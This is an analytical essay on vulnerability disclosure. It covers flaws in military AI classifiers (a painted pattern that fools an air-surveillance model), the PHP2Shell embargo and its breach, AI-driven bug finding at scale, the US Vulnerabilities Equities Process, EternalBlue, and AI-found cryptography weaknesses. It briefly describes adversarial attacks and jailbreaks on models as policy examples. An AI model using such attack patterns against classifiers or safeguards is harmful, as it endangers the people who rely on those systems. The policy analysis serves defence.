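CERT/CC is probably the best choice after the vendor. It accepts reports on any company's systems and allows anonymity, and its form asks about plans for publication. Cattell and colleagues recount that it once issued a public note about a way to fool a malware detector based on machine learning, although the flaw never received a CVE number. CISA would be less useful here because sharing information under its playbook for AI incidents and vulnerabilities is voluntary (CISA, 2025), and the Pentagon is responsible for defending military networks.

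The vendor may know that the military is a customer but be forbidden to say so. The military can't safely confirm that the flaw affects it, because that would tell an adversary which pattern to paint on an aircraft. Denying every flaw that does not affect it would also be risky, because its silence about this one would then reveal that it is affected. It therefore has to refuse to comment on any flaw.

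Only the unit can find out whether its modified copy still has the flaw, so the vendor has to send the unit the researcher's images. If the vendor sends the images from every serious report to every government customer, the message won't reveal who is affected. But each new recipient could leak the report, and a government could use the flaw against other users of the model.

The danger is greatest when the researcher publishes the flaw. The vendor might fix the public model within 60 days while the unit still runs an older copy on an isolated network. The researcher, who sees a fixed product, then publishes the pattern on the agreed date. The vendor could ask for more time without giving the real reason, but the researcher could refuse. Letting the duty officer see the sensor's image would still be the unit's best protection, since it also helps against flaws that nobody has reported.

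### Information-sharing centres and legal duties

An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange warnings about threats. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one covering AI. In February 2026 a CISA official said the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported the official as saying that the administration wanted to "get that relationship right".

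The government has moved faster on software vulnerabilities than on flaws in AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June, created a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the White House announced its launch in July. The order doesn't mention flaws in AI models. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an industry group announced plans in August for its own Shared AI Findings Exchange.

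Companies' willingness to share information depends partly on legal protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says that a new federal council for discussing threats lacks the liability protections its predecessor offered. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was also close to expiring in November 2026, when the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

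Legal reporting duties mostly begin after harm has occurred. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but ExecutiveGov reported that the administration had delayed the law's final regulations until May 2026. Neither law would require anyone to tell the air-surveillance unit about the painted airliner before an adversary used it.

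## Disclosing vulnerabilities that AI finds

By late 2026, AI models were finding hundreds of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, including programs that an air-surveillance unit might run. The case for keeping them secret for a while assumes that attackers don't already know about them, others will be slow to rediscover them, the vendor will fix them, everyone who knows will keep the secret, and users will get the fixes before attackers can exploit the vulnerabilities. In October 2026, one vulnerability in the programming language PHP tested all five assumptions.

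### Hundreds of vulnerabilities at a time

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Vendors have more vulnerabilities to repair as models get better at finding them, and less time to repair them as exploitation improves.

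OpenAI has a similar programme, Patch the Planet, which Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* compares with Glasswing. It pairs OpenAI's models with security engineers who help open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the programme found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects.

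By November, OpenAI had automated much more of the work. Its paper *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated a patch for each. All the vulnerabilities would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, which a hostile intelligence service could easily afford. But someone still has to review the patches, and even at an hour each, that would take one kernel developer more than five months of full-time work.

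Maintainers also have to deal with incorrect reports. Between July and late October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In June, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers have more reports to sort in the same limited time, and says its engineers review findings first to reduce the burden.

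### A problem PHP's developers had noticed in 2024

PHP2Shell is the name given to two related vulnerabilities in PHP, which more than 70 percent of websites use by some estimates. The first involved PHP's limit on how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at a certain moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. On one common type of web server, an attacker could use this to run their own code without logging in, before the website's own program had started. The second vulnerability arose when a fatal error left PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request.

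The security company Quarkslab had audited PHP over two months in 2024. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that a limited budget restricted the audit's scope. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a core developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it. The security team suspected that an exploit was possible but couldn't find one. Every repair it considered would break existing programs, create new ways to crash a server, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

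The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". The delay suggests that a vendor will not necessarily repair a vulnerability when it has time. It is not evidence against deadlines, because PHP had none. The finder worked for PHP, so no outsider was waiting to publish. The Foundation has since begun to let the security team decide by majority. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation also wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for security work.

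### Three finders in two weeks

Earlier in 2026, the Foundation arranged a scan of PHP with Mythos, but the memory problem became its top priority only on 11 August, when the security company Calif reported a working attack. Calif had begun auditing PHP 12 days earlier as part of Patch the Planet. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI's own researchers reported the same cause, also on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported further attacks on 24 August.

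Volker Dusch, who works on AI security for the Foundation, recalled that Calif asked for an urgent meeting and showed a small exploit running. Everyone on the security team agreed it was real once they saw it, he says in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The argument had gone unsettled for two years while the risk was only theoretical.

Rediscovery was therefore much faster than the 2017 studies by RAND and by Herr and colleagues had suggested. But one bug can't establish a new rate, and the discoveries were not entirely independent, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme. Wiz's report is better evidence that people with good models will find the same vulnerability at about the same time.

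### Ten weeks of secrecy

The public patch came 71 days after Calif's report. PHP's developers release source code, but most people install PHP from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distributor had to prepare its own package. The team also helped adapt the fix to old versions that PHP no longer supports. Companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors eventually took part, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board.

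Work on the code took much of the time. The same mistake could occur in many places, and Dusch said missing one would mean another release. Under the 60-day deadline that Project Zero plans to adopt in February 2027, the details would have come out on 10 October, 11 days before the patch. A firm deadline might have made everyone work faster, but the PHP developers were already working through weekends by the end.

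The group kept the secret for nearly ten weeks, which is impressive for a group of that size, but secrecy broke down in the last few days. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the same problem that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details on Saturday and helped test the fixes.

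On Tuesday 20 October, the identifiers of the two vulnerabilities began circulating online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies spread after Calif deleted the video, and that the Foundation believes it helped people develop exploits. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, but could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

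Chainguard published its repaired version at 07:41 UTC that Wednesday, more than six hours early. Attackers could now study the fix while nearly all other PHP users still had no patch. Lorenc gave three reasons: his company had needed very little effort to find the bug and build an exploit, much about the coming fix was already public, and he believed attacks had begun. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) quotes Adermann's reply that Chainguard acted "without any communication with the PHP team". Lorenc says he notified the disclosure group immediately. Both could be right if his message went only to group members outside the PHP team, but neither account lists the recipients.

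Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ends at the first sign of probing will never last. This is persuasive if probing was all the companies had seen. If attackers had a working exploit, Chainguard's decision is easier to defend, since it made its repaired version available to everyone, not just its customers.

Owners of hundreds of websites, including government sites, took them offline on the day of the release. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that many did so before the patches came out. Advocates of full disclosure would cite this as proof that users who know about the danger can protect themselves without a patch.

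### Whether attackers had a working exploit

Accounts differ on what happened before the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) cites Amazon, which recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the first attempts to 17 October, although its headline uses the word "exploitation".

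| Source | What it reports before the patch | A successful attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenc of Chainguard | Several security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night | Implied |
| Adermann of the PHP Foundation | The companies had reported only people probing and trying to exploit PHP | No |
| The PHP Foundation | Its team examined exploits circulating on Tuesday and found none that worked | No |
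| Dusch | Several exploits in public screenshots worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP's environment | No |
| Amazon, through InfoQ | An attempt on 17 October | Not stated |

Calif had a working exploit in August, and Chainguard says it built one in October. The dispute is over whether an attacker had one too. An attempt on 17 October shows that somebody outside Amazon knew roughly what to try, but that person might have been a member of the disclosure group testing a defence. Nobody has published evidence of a successful attack before the patch, which is fairly good evidence against widespread criminal use. It is much weaker evidence against use by an intelligence service, which would have tried the exploit on a few valuable targets and left little trace.

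*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI had found the vulnerabilities before attackers did. The claim is plausible for August but had become doubtful by mid-October, so the finders may have lost their lead over attackers before the embargo ended.

### After the patch

Mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out. Many operators were not ready and, according to InfoQ, spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether they had installed it. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Only 85,000 of them, fewer than 2 percent, had been on the latest version before the emergency release, and at least 758,000 were on versions that PHP no longer supports. Those figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a distributor may fix an old version without changing its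 version number, and not every PHP server was vulnerable. Even so, Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

The assumption that fixes reach users before attackers can use them therefore failed for a large part of the web. It had failed in a similar case involving WordPress, a program for building websites. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* reports that the first probe reached a network of decoy machines the morning after WordPress fixed a vulnerability. A working attack followed that evening, and mass exploitation began about 16 hours after the first probe. ELLIO thinks the attackers studied the fix to work out how to exploit the vulnerability. WordPress had forced automatic updates where it could, so many real sites may have had the patch by then, but a company that installs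 updates once a week would have been too late.

The repair was also incomplete after ten weeks of private work. On 23 October, PHP warned about another way to attack servers running PHP and advised users to turn off a feature that tracks file uploads. Dusch called the problem minor by comparison. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, says that a patch was due on 19 November, which left the vulnerability public but unpatched for almost four weeks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven critical vulnerabilities that day, including one left by the incomplete PHP2Shell repair.

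### OpenAI's plan for the next case

OpenAI used the PHP response to draw up a five-stage process for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. It says it has already found several other significant ones and expects the number to rise sharply. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the vulnerability, then write and test a fix. They use leading AI models to look for ways around the patch and for similar mistakes elsewhere.
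2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write filters.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
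5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

Under the plan, whether an organisation is told first depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. The responders should apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information its job requires. A company watching for attacks might get a description of suspicious network traffic, while one testing a defence might need a working exploit. The participants would reconsider the disclosure date if an attack occurred, the vulnerability leaked, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk.

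These rules would not have kept Chainguard out, because it distributes PHP, needed time to package the fix and presumably seemed trustworthy. The plan's conditions for changing the date could also lead to the same argument over whether an attempted attack counts as exploitation. A clearer rule would specify who can end the embargo and what evidence they need.

Suppose the air-surveillance unit uses PHP in the program that displays images to its duty officer. The unit can keep secrets and needs a long time to update an isolated network, so it easily meets two of the criteria. It protects a country's airspace but not other PHP users, so a maintainer might reasonably give it lower priority than Debian or Cloudflare. The unit might also refuse to apply, because asking for early notice would tell outsiders what software it runs. A government could receive the warning on its behalf, which would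 avoid that disclosure but add another party to the secret.

OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long embargoes should last and how to repair versions that no longer receive updates. It also asks whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This might fix some machines that would otherwise never be patched. But it would mean using an attacker's method on a live system, and a mistake could take down a hospital's website or cause more serious harm.

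### Is confidentiality still worth the trouble?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks much of the old bargain between software maintainers and security researchers no longer holds. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he recalls telling new colleagues that maintainers could ignore ordinary bug reports but owed security researchers a quick response and credit. The researchers had earned this by offering scarce insight and keeping vulnerabilities secret until a fix was ready.

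Valsorda argues that vulnerability reports from strangers and embargoes are both less valuable now. He says language models are as good as almost any researcher at finding vulnerabilities, and both maintainers and attackers can use them. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger's report helps no more with this than a model's output does. Embargoes matter less because attackers can find vulnerabilities with their own models instead of waiting for publication. Maintainers should therefore focus on sorting findings, fixing them quickly and preventing new ones. Valsorda had thought that curl went too far in suspending reports, but by the time he finished the essay he could no longer find an argument against it.

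Chainguard's work that Friday night is strong evidence for Valsorda's view, but Chainguard already knew that PHP had a serious vulnerability, so it didn't have to search hundreds of other programs. Calif's report was also more useful than the average model output, because it included an exploit that ended a two-year argument. Maintainers who stopped reading reports from strangers would miss the good ones too. Valsorda makes an exception for researchers the maintainers already trust, which would cover Calif but not a talented newcomer.

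Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and distributes PHP with it, defended coordination five days after the PHP release. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, however fast AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities. Red Hat has a commercial interest in coordination, since early notice lets it have packages ready for its customers. Its position is still consistent with the PHP case, where a fix in the source code protects hardly anyone until distributors have packaged it.

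A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a repair takes *T* days whether or not the vulnerability is public, and that users can't protect themselves before it arrives. If the finder publishes on the first day, users are exposed for all *T* days. Under an embargo that holds, they are exposed only once an attacker finds the vulnerability independently. If the chance of this is about *h* per day, the average exposure is

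*T* − (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*

| Attackers' chance of finding it each day | Average exposure, 71-day repair | Average exposure, 30-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 days | 0.4 days |
| 2% | 33 days | 7 days |
| 20% | 66 days | 25 days |

In the first row, which is close to the conditions in the 2017 studies, secrecy prevents nearly all the exposure. In the last, where attackers find the vulnerability in five days on average, a 71-day embargo saves users only about five days of exposure, and Valsorda is nearly right. In the middle row, cutting the repair time from 71 days to 30 reduces the exposure by more than three-quarters, so as rediscovery gets faster, it makes sense to shorten embargoes well before abandoning them. Nobody has measured *h* for attackers with current models, and it must differ greatly between a popular program and an obscure one.

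The calculation understates the value of secrecy because it treats one attacker with the vulnerability as no better than thousands, but it also overstates that value because it leaves out the website owners who protected themselves by going offline.

### Committing to a vulnerability without revealing it

If a laboratory such as OpenAI announces 948 vulnerabilities in Linux but withholds the details until developers have fixed them, outsiders can't tell whether the vulnerabilities are real. If the laboratory published a hash commitment to each report and opened the commitment once the patch was out, anyone could check that it had written the report by the commitment date.

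A commitment would also have helped Chainguard. Lorenc says that his company found the PHP vulnerability on Friday night, before it received the details on Saturday. If Chainguard had published a commitment on Friday, it could now prove that it had the details by then. It still could not prove that it had found them without help, because the hash would be the same if someone had leaked the details to Chainguard.

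An unopened commitment gives a vendor no evidence that a report is genuine, since anyone can hash nonsense. A laboratory could make its claim easier to test by committing to all 948 reports together and letting the kernel's developers choose 30 at random to examine in private. If a tenth of the reports were bogus, the chance that all 30 would be genuine is about 4 percent (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). The developers would have to be able to judge the reports, and they would then have to fix the 30 vulnerabilities they learned about. The remaining commitments would stop the laboratory from quietly replacing bogus reports later, provided it had promised to open every one by a certain date.

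### Proving that an exploit exists

A zero-knowledge proof can immediately convince a sceptic that a researcher knows an input that makes a program break a particular rule, without revealing that input. For the program that registers visitors to an air base, the rule would be that it never writes outside the memory reserved for a visitor's name.

1. The researcher and the vendor agree on the exact version of the program, identified by its hash, and on what counts as a failure.
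2. The researcher runs the program on the secret input and records what the processor does at each step.
3. Software turns the record into equations. They have a solution only if every step follows from the one before under the processor's rules, and some step breaks the memory rule.
4. The researcher proves in zero knowledge that they know a solution.

Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues built a system called Cheesecloth that produced such proofs for known vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, in old versions of real software. The proofs take more computation as the program runs for longer. An attack on PHP would be harder to prove than one on the visitor program, because the equations would have to describe the behaviour of a web server as well as PHP.

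Agreeing on the program's hash would expose fakes like the screenshots posted in October, which showed exploits that worked only on modified software. The people who posted them could not have produced a proof for the official version. The air-surveillance unit could also use a stranger's proof to decide whether to disconnect its display program, and the stranger would not have to give a working exploit to a foreign military.

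The proof would not help the vendor fix the vulnerability, since it hides the details a programmer needs. It is most useful to a researcher who suspects the vendor will ignore the report, or who wants to convince the vendor's customers that a vulnerability remains unfixed. It can't show that the program is vulnerable as people actually configure it, unless the agreed statement includes the configuration. It also can't show that the researcher has not already sold the exploit.

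Attackers would also learn from a public proof that the program contains a vulnerability worth looking for. In the past this would have helped them little, because an expert might have needed months to find the vulnerability. On 16 October, Chainguard had little more than such a hint about PHP, and it says it found the vulnerability in one night.

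## When a government holds the flaw: keep it or disclose it

Suppose the air-surveillance unit's national intelligence service finds a vulnerability in the program that displays images to the duty officer, and a rival air force runs the same program. If the service keeps the vulnerability secret, it may be able to spy on the rival's command posts, but the duty officer's computer stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. If the service tells the vendor, the patch will protect both air forces.

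Cold War codebreakers faced this choice less often, because many of the machines they attacked were used only by the other side. Today, rival governments run much of the same commercial software.

### The American equities process

The US government makes this choice through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which each agency's stake in the decision is called an equity. Officials first acknowledged the VEP in 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, and more came out through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to the student article *On VEP*. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It’s Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, welcomed it as a reversal of the earlier secrecy. Under the charter:

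1. An agency that holds a newly discovered vulnerability, not yet publicly known, reports it to a secretariat run by NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five more to claim an equity and agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, experts from both sides have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if it can and by vote if it can't. An agency that loses may take the case to the National Security Council.
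5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it is to keep the vulnerability, the board reconsiders each year.

The board's members come from the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They weigh four kinds of considerations. The first is defensive and includes how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the vulnerability, and whether users would install a patch. The second is the vulnerability's value for spying, police work and military operations. The third is the damage to relations with industry if the secret came out, and the fourth is the damage to relations with other countries.

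The board can also choose an option between secrecy and full disclosure. It can limit how agencies use the vulnerability, publish advice that reduces the danger without explaining why, or give American and allied government bodies a classified warning. Such a warning would suit the air-surveillance unit but leave civilian users exposed.

The review process has large exceptions. Agreements with foreign partners or suppliers can restrict what the government may disclose, and a company that sells an exploit has good reason to insist on secrecy, since a patch would make the exploit useless. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a locked iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the vulnerability for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The charter also excludes poor configurations and devices designed without security features.

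Outsiders can't judge how well the process works. The first public count showed that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had decided to keep in earlier years, but omitted how many it still held. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, found too little accountability, transparency and public trust. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists demands for private-sector representatives, shorter retention and more frequent reviews. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, but the government abolished that post within a year, as *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities* notes.

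Michael Daniel, one of the best-known defenders of the VEP, held the coordinator's post in 2014 and explained the process to the public then. By September 2026 he wanted to change it. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities demands changes to how the government retains them. The scale supports their argument. A single OpenAI run on the Linux kernel confirmed about 24 times as many vulnerabilities as the government disclosed in all of 2023, and a committee of ten agencies can't debate each one.

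### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing service. It could take over a computer across a network without a password or any action by the user.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2012 or earlier | NSA begins using the exploit |
| March 2016 | A Chinese group is using tools closely related to NSA's, as the security company Symantec later found |
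| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch, after a warning from NSA |
| 14 April 2017 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, which the US and Britain blamed on North Korea, spreads worldwide |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which they blamed on Russia, uses the same exploit |

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service.

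According to The Washington Post, NSA officials had discussed whether the vulnerability was too dangerous to keep. One former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" because it produced so much intelligence. It is not publicly known whether the review board ever considered the vulnerability. Nearly every defensive criterion favoured disclosure, because Windows was so widely used and an attacker needed no prior access.

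Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of the damage from WannaCry. A patch released in 2012 would have had five years to spread, and it would have reached Windows XP, which received routine updates until 2014. Defenders of NSA's decision point out that the actual patch came out 59 days before WannaCry, and that most of the infected computers could have installed it. With earlier disclosure, the government would also have lost intelligence whose value only it can assess.

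A government may also lose a secret exploit by using it against a competent adversary. Symantec thought the Chinese group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the group didn't need to steal anything from NSA's own computers.

NSA has since disclosed serious vulnerabilities. In *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*, Loomis and Scott (2021) describe one in Windows 10 that would have let attackers read encrypted web traffic and pass off malware as legitimate software. NSA reported it to Microsoft and announced in January 2020 that it had done so.

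### Other governments' rules

The VEP covers what the government's own agencies find or acquire. China and the EU also require companies to report vulnerabilities to the state.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 regulation | Vulnerabilities in a company's own products | 48 hours, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026 | Vulnerabilities in a company's own products that attackers are actively exploiting | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
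| UN norm of 2015 | Nothing compulsory | None |

China's rule gives the state details of vulnerabilities that usually have no patch yet. It also forbids people to give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares the reports it receives with the national computer emergency team. That team's partners included part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company that had worked with the military. This shows that spies could get the reports, but not that they used a particular one. Microsoft judged in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups.

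Chinese companies have reason to take the ministry seriously. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4j vulnerability and reported it to the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

The EU's duty is narrower because it applies only when someone is already exploiting the flaw. Even so, dozens of security experts warned in 2023 that it would create a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities that governments could misuse or hackers could steal. The final law lets a national team delay passing on a sensitive report, which reduces the risk of a leak, but the team that first receives the report still knows about the flaw. Products made exclusively for defence are exempt, so the law would cover the commercial display program on the duty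 officer's computer but not a classifier built only for the military.

Under the UN norm on responsible reporting, states should also share information on remedies. The norm is voluntary and doesn't explicitly require a state to report flaws that its own spies find, so a government can endorse it and still stockpile those flaws.

### The SharePoint leak

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of vulnerabilities so they can prepare defences before a patch comes out. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, said members of the programme received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Attacks began on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released the patch.

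The patch was also incomplete, and by late July attackers had broken into some 400 organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. According to Bloomberg, it investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the details, but nobody has publicly proved a leak. The timing fits one, though the attackers might have found the vulnerability themselves or learned of it elsewhere.

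Microsoft nonetheless stopped giving demonstration exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those companies now get a written description when the patch comes out. The change makes sense even if there was no leak, because a Chinese company can't reliably promise to keep a secret from its own government. But the affected companies' customers start preparing their defences later than everyone else.

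### What AI changes in each argument

The case for keeping a vulnerability rests on the first four premises below. The case for disclosing it rests on the last two and on doubts about the first four.

| Premise | Before AI | With AI discovery |
|---|---|---|
| It provides intelligence the state can't get another way | True of a few, such as EternalBlue | Weaker while substitutes are cheap to find |
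| Nobody else will find it soon | RAND's figure was about 6 percent a year | Much weaker |
| Nobody will steal it or learn from its use | Failed for EternalBlue | Weaker, since AI agents can study captured attacks |
| The rival is more exposed to it than the state's own people | Rarely true of shared software | Little change |
| A patch would reach users in time | Often false | Uncertain, since AI speeds up both repairs and attacks on unpatched machines |
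| The state can do without it | Disputed | Stronger while substitutes are cheap to find |

The second premise changes most. If the chance that someone else finds a vulnerability is 6 percent a year, a state that keeps one for five years faces about a one in four chance of rediscovery. If the chance were 0.5 percent a day, it would reach 84 percent within a year, and the board's annual review would usually come too late. Hackers have already used AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, in a case Google reported in May 2026 as the first of its kind, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*.

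Rediscovery reduces the value of storing a vulnerability more than the value of using it immediately. An agency might respond by attacking within days and disclosing soon afterwards. This would protect the public sooner but could make spies act hastily.

Cheap discovery also makes it easier for a spy agency to disclose a vulnerability, because it can look for another for about $1,270, the price of each of OpenAI's Linux findings. This may change if vendors use the same models to remove vulnerabilities from their code, because the few that remained would be worth more to spies, who would be more tempted to keep them.

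In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI to bring back incidents caused by widespread vulnerabilities, like the SQL Slammer worm of 2003. That worm led the investment bank where he worked to disconnect from the internet for a week. If he is right, the VEP should give more weight to how many people use a product. On balance, AI strengthens the case for disclosing vulnerabilities in popular software, but it has less effect on the case for keeping secret a flaw in a weapon that only a rival uses.

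### A flaw in a rival's AI model

A flaw in a rival's model at first seems easier to keep than one in shared software. A state could retrain its own model without giving the rival the repair, while a patch for shared software usually protects both sides.

But the state first has to find out which of its own models have the flaw. Attacks on one model often work on others. If a spy agency finds a pattern that makes a rival's classifier mistake airliners for military aircraft, it should assume that its own air-surveillance unit may have the same weakness until it has tested the pattern there. The agency could run that test secretly. It would be much harder to test and repair every commercial model that the country's airports and hospitals use without telling the vendors, and any vendor the agency told could leak the secret.

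The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) gives little guidance on jailbreaks. Its charter excludes the misuse of a device's available features, and an agency could argue that a jailbreak is such misuse. A clearer rule would cover any repeatable way to make a model violate its safety or security policy, and would require the agency to test domestic models for the flaw before asking to keep it secret.

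Flaws in warning systems deserve a stricter disclosure rule, because a third country could find the same pattern and use it to make the rival believe it was under attack. Both states would be safer if the rival fixed its classifier. But disclosing the flaw would reveal how much the state's spies knew about the system, and the rival might suspect that the suggested repair was a trap. The state could reduce that suspicion by sending a few example images and letting the rival design its own repair.

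### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 AI companies told the government about weaknesses they had found that affect nearly everyone, including the government itself. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks with the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so.

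On 2 December NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers. It also told operators to remove several cryptographic methods not approved for government use, some of which are common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

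None of them named the broken method. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods, were affected. Valsorda inferred from NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. These are inferences and hearsay. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring old methods but named no method either.

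An encryption scheme may be called "broken" even if the attack is impractical. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. A method that took 2^100 steps would count as a break, but a cluster performing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. If somebody improved the method to 2^80 steps, the same cluster would need two weeks. Officials can therefore have good reason to hurry even when they are right that there is no immediate threat.

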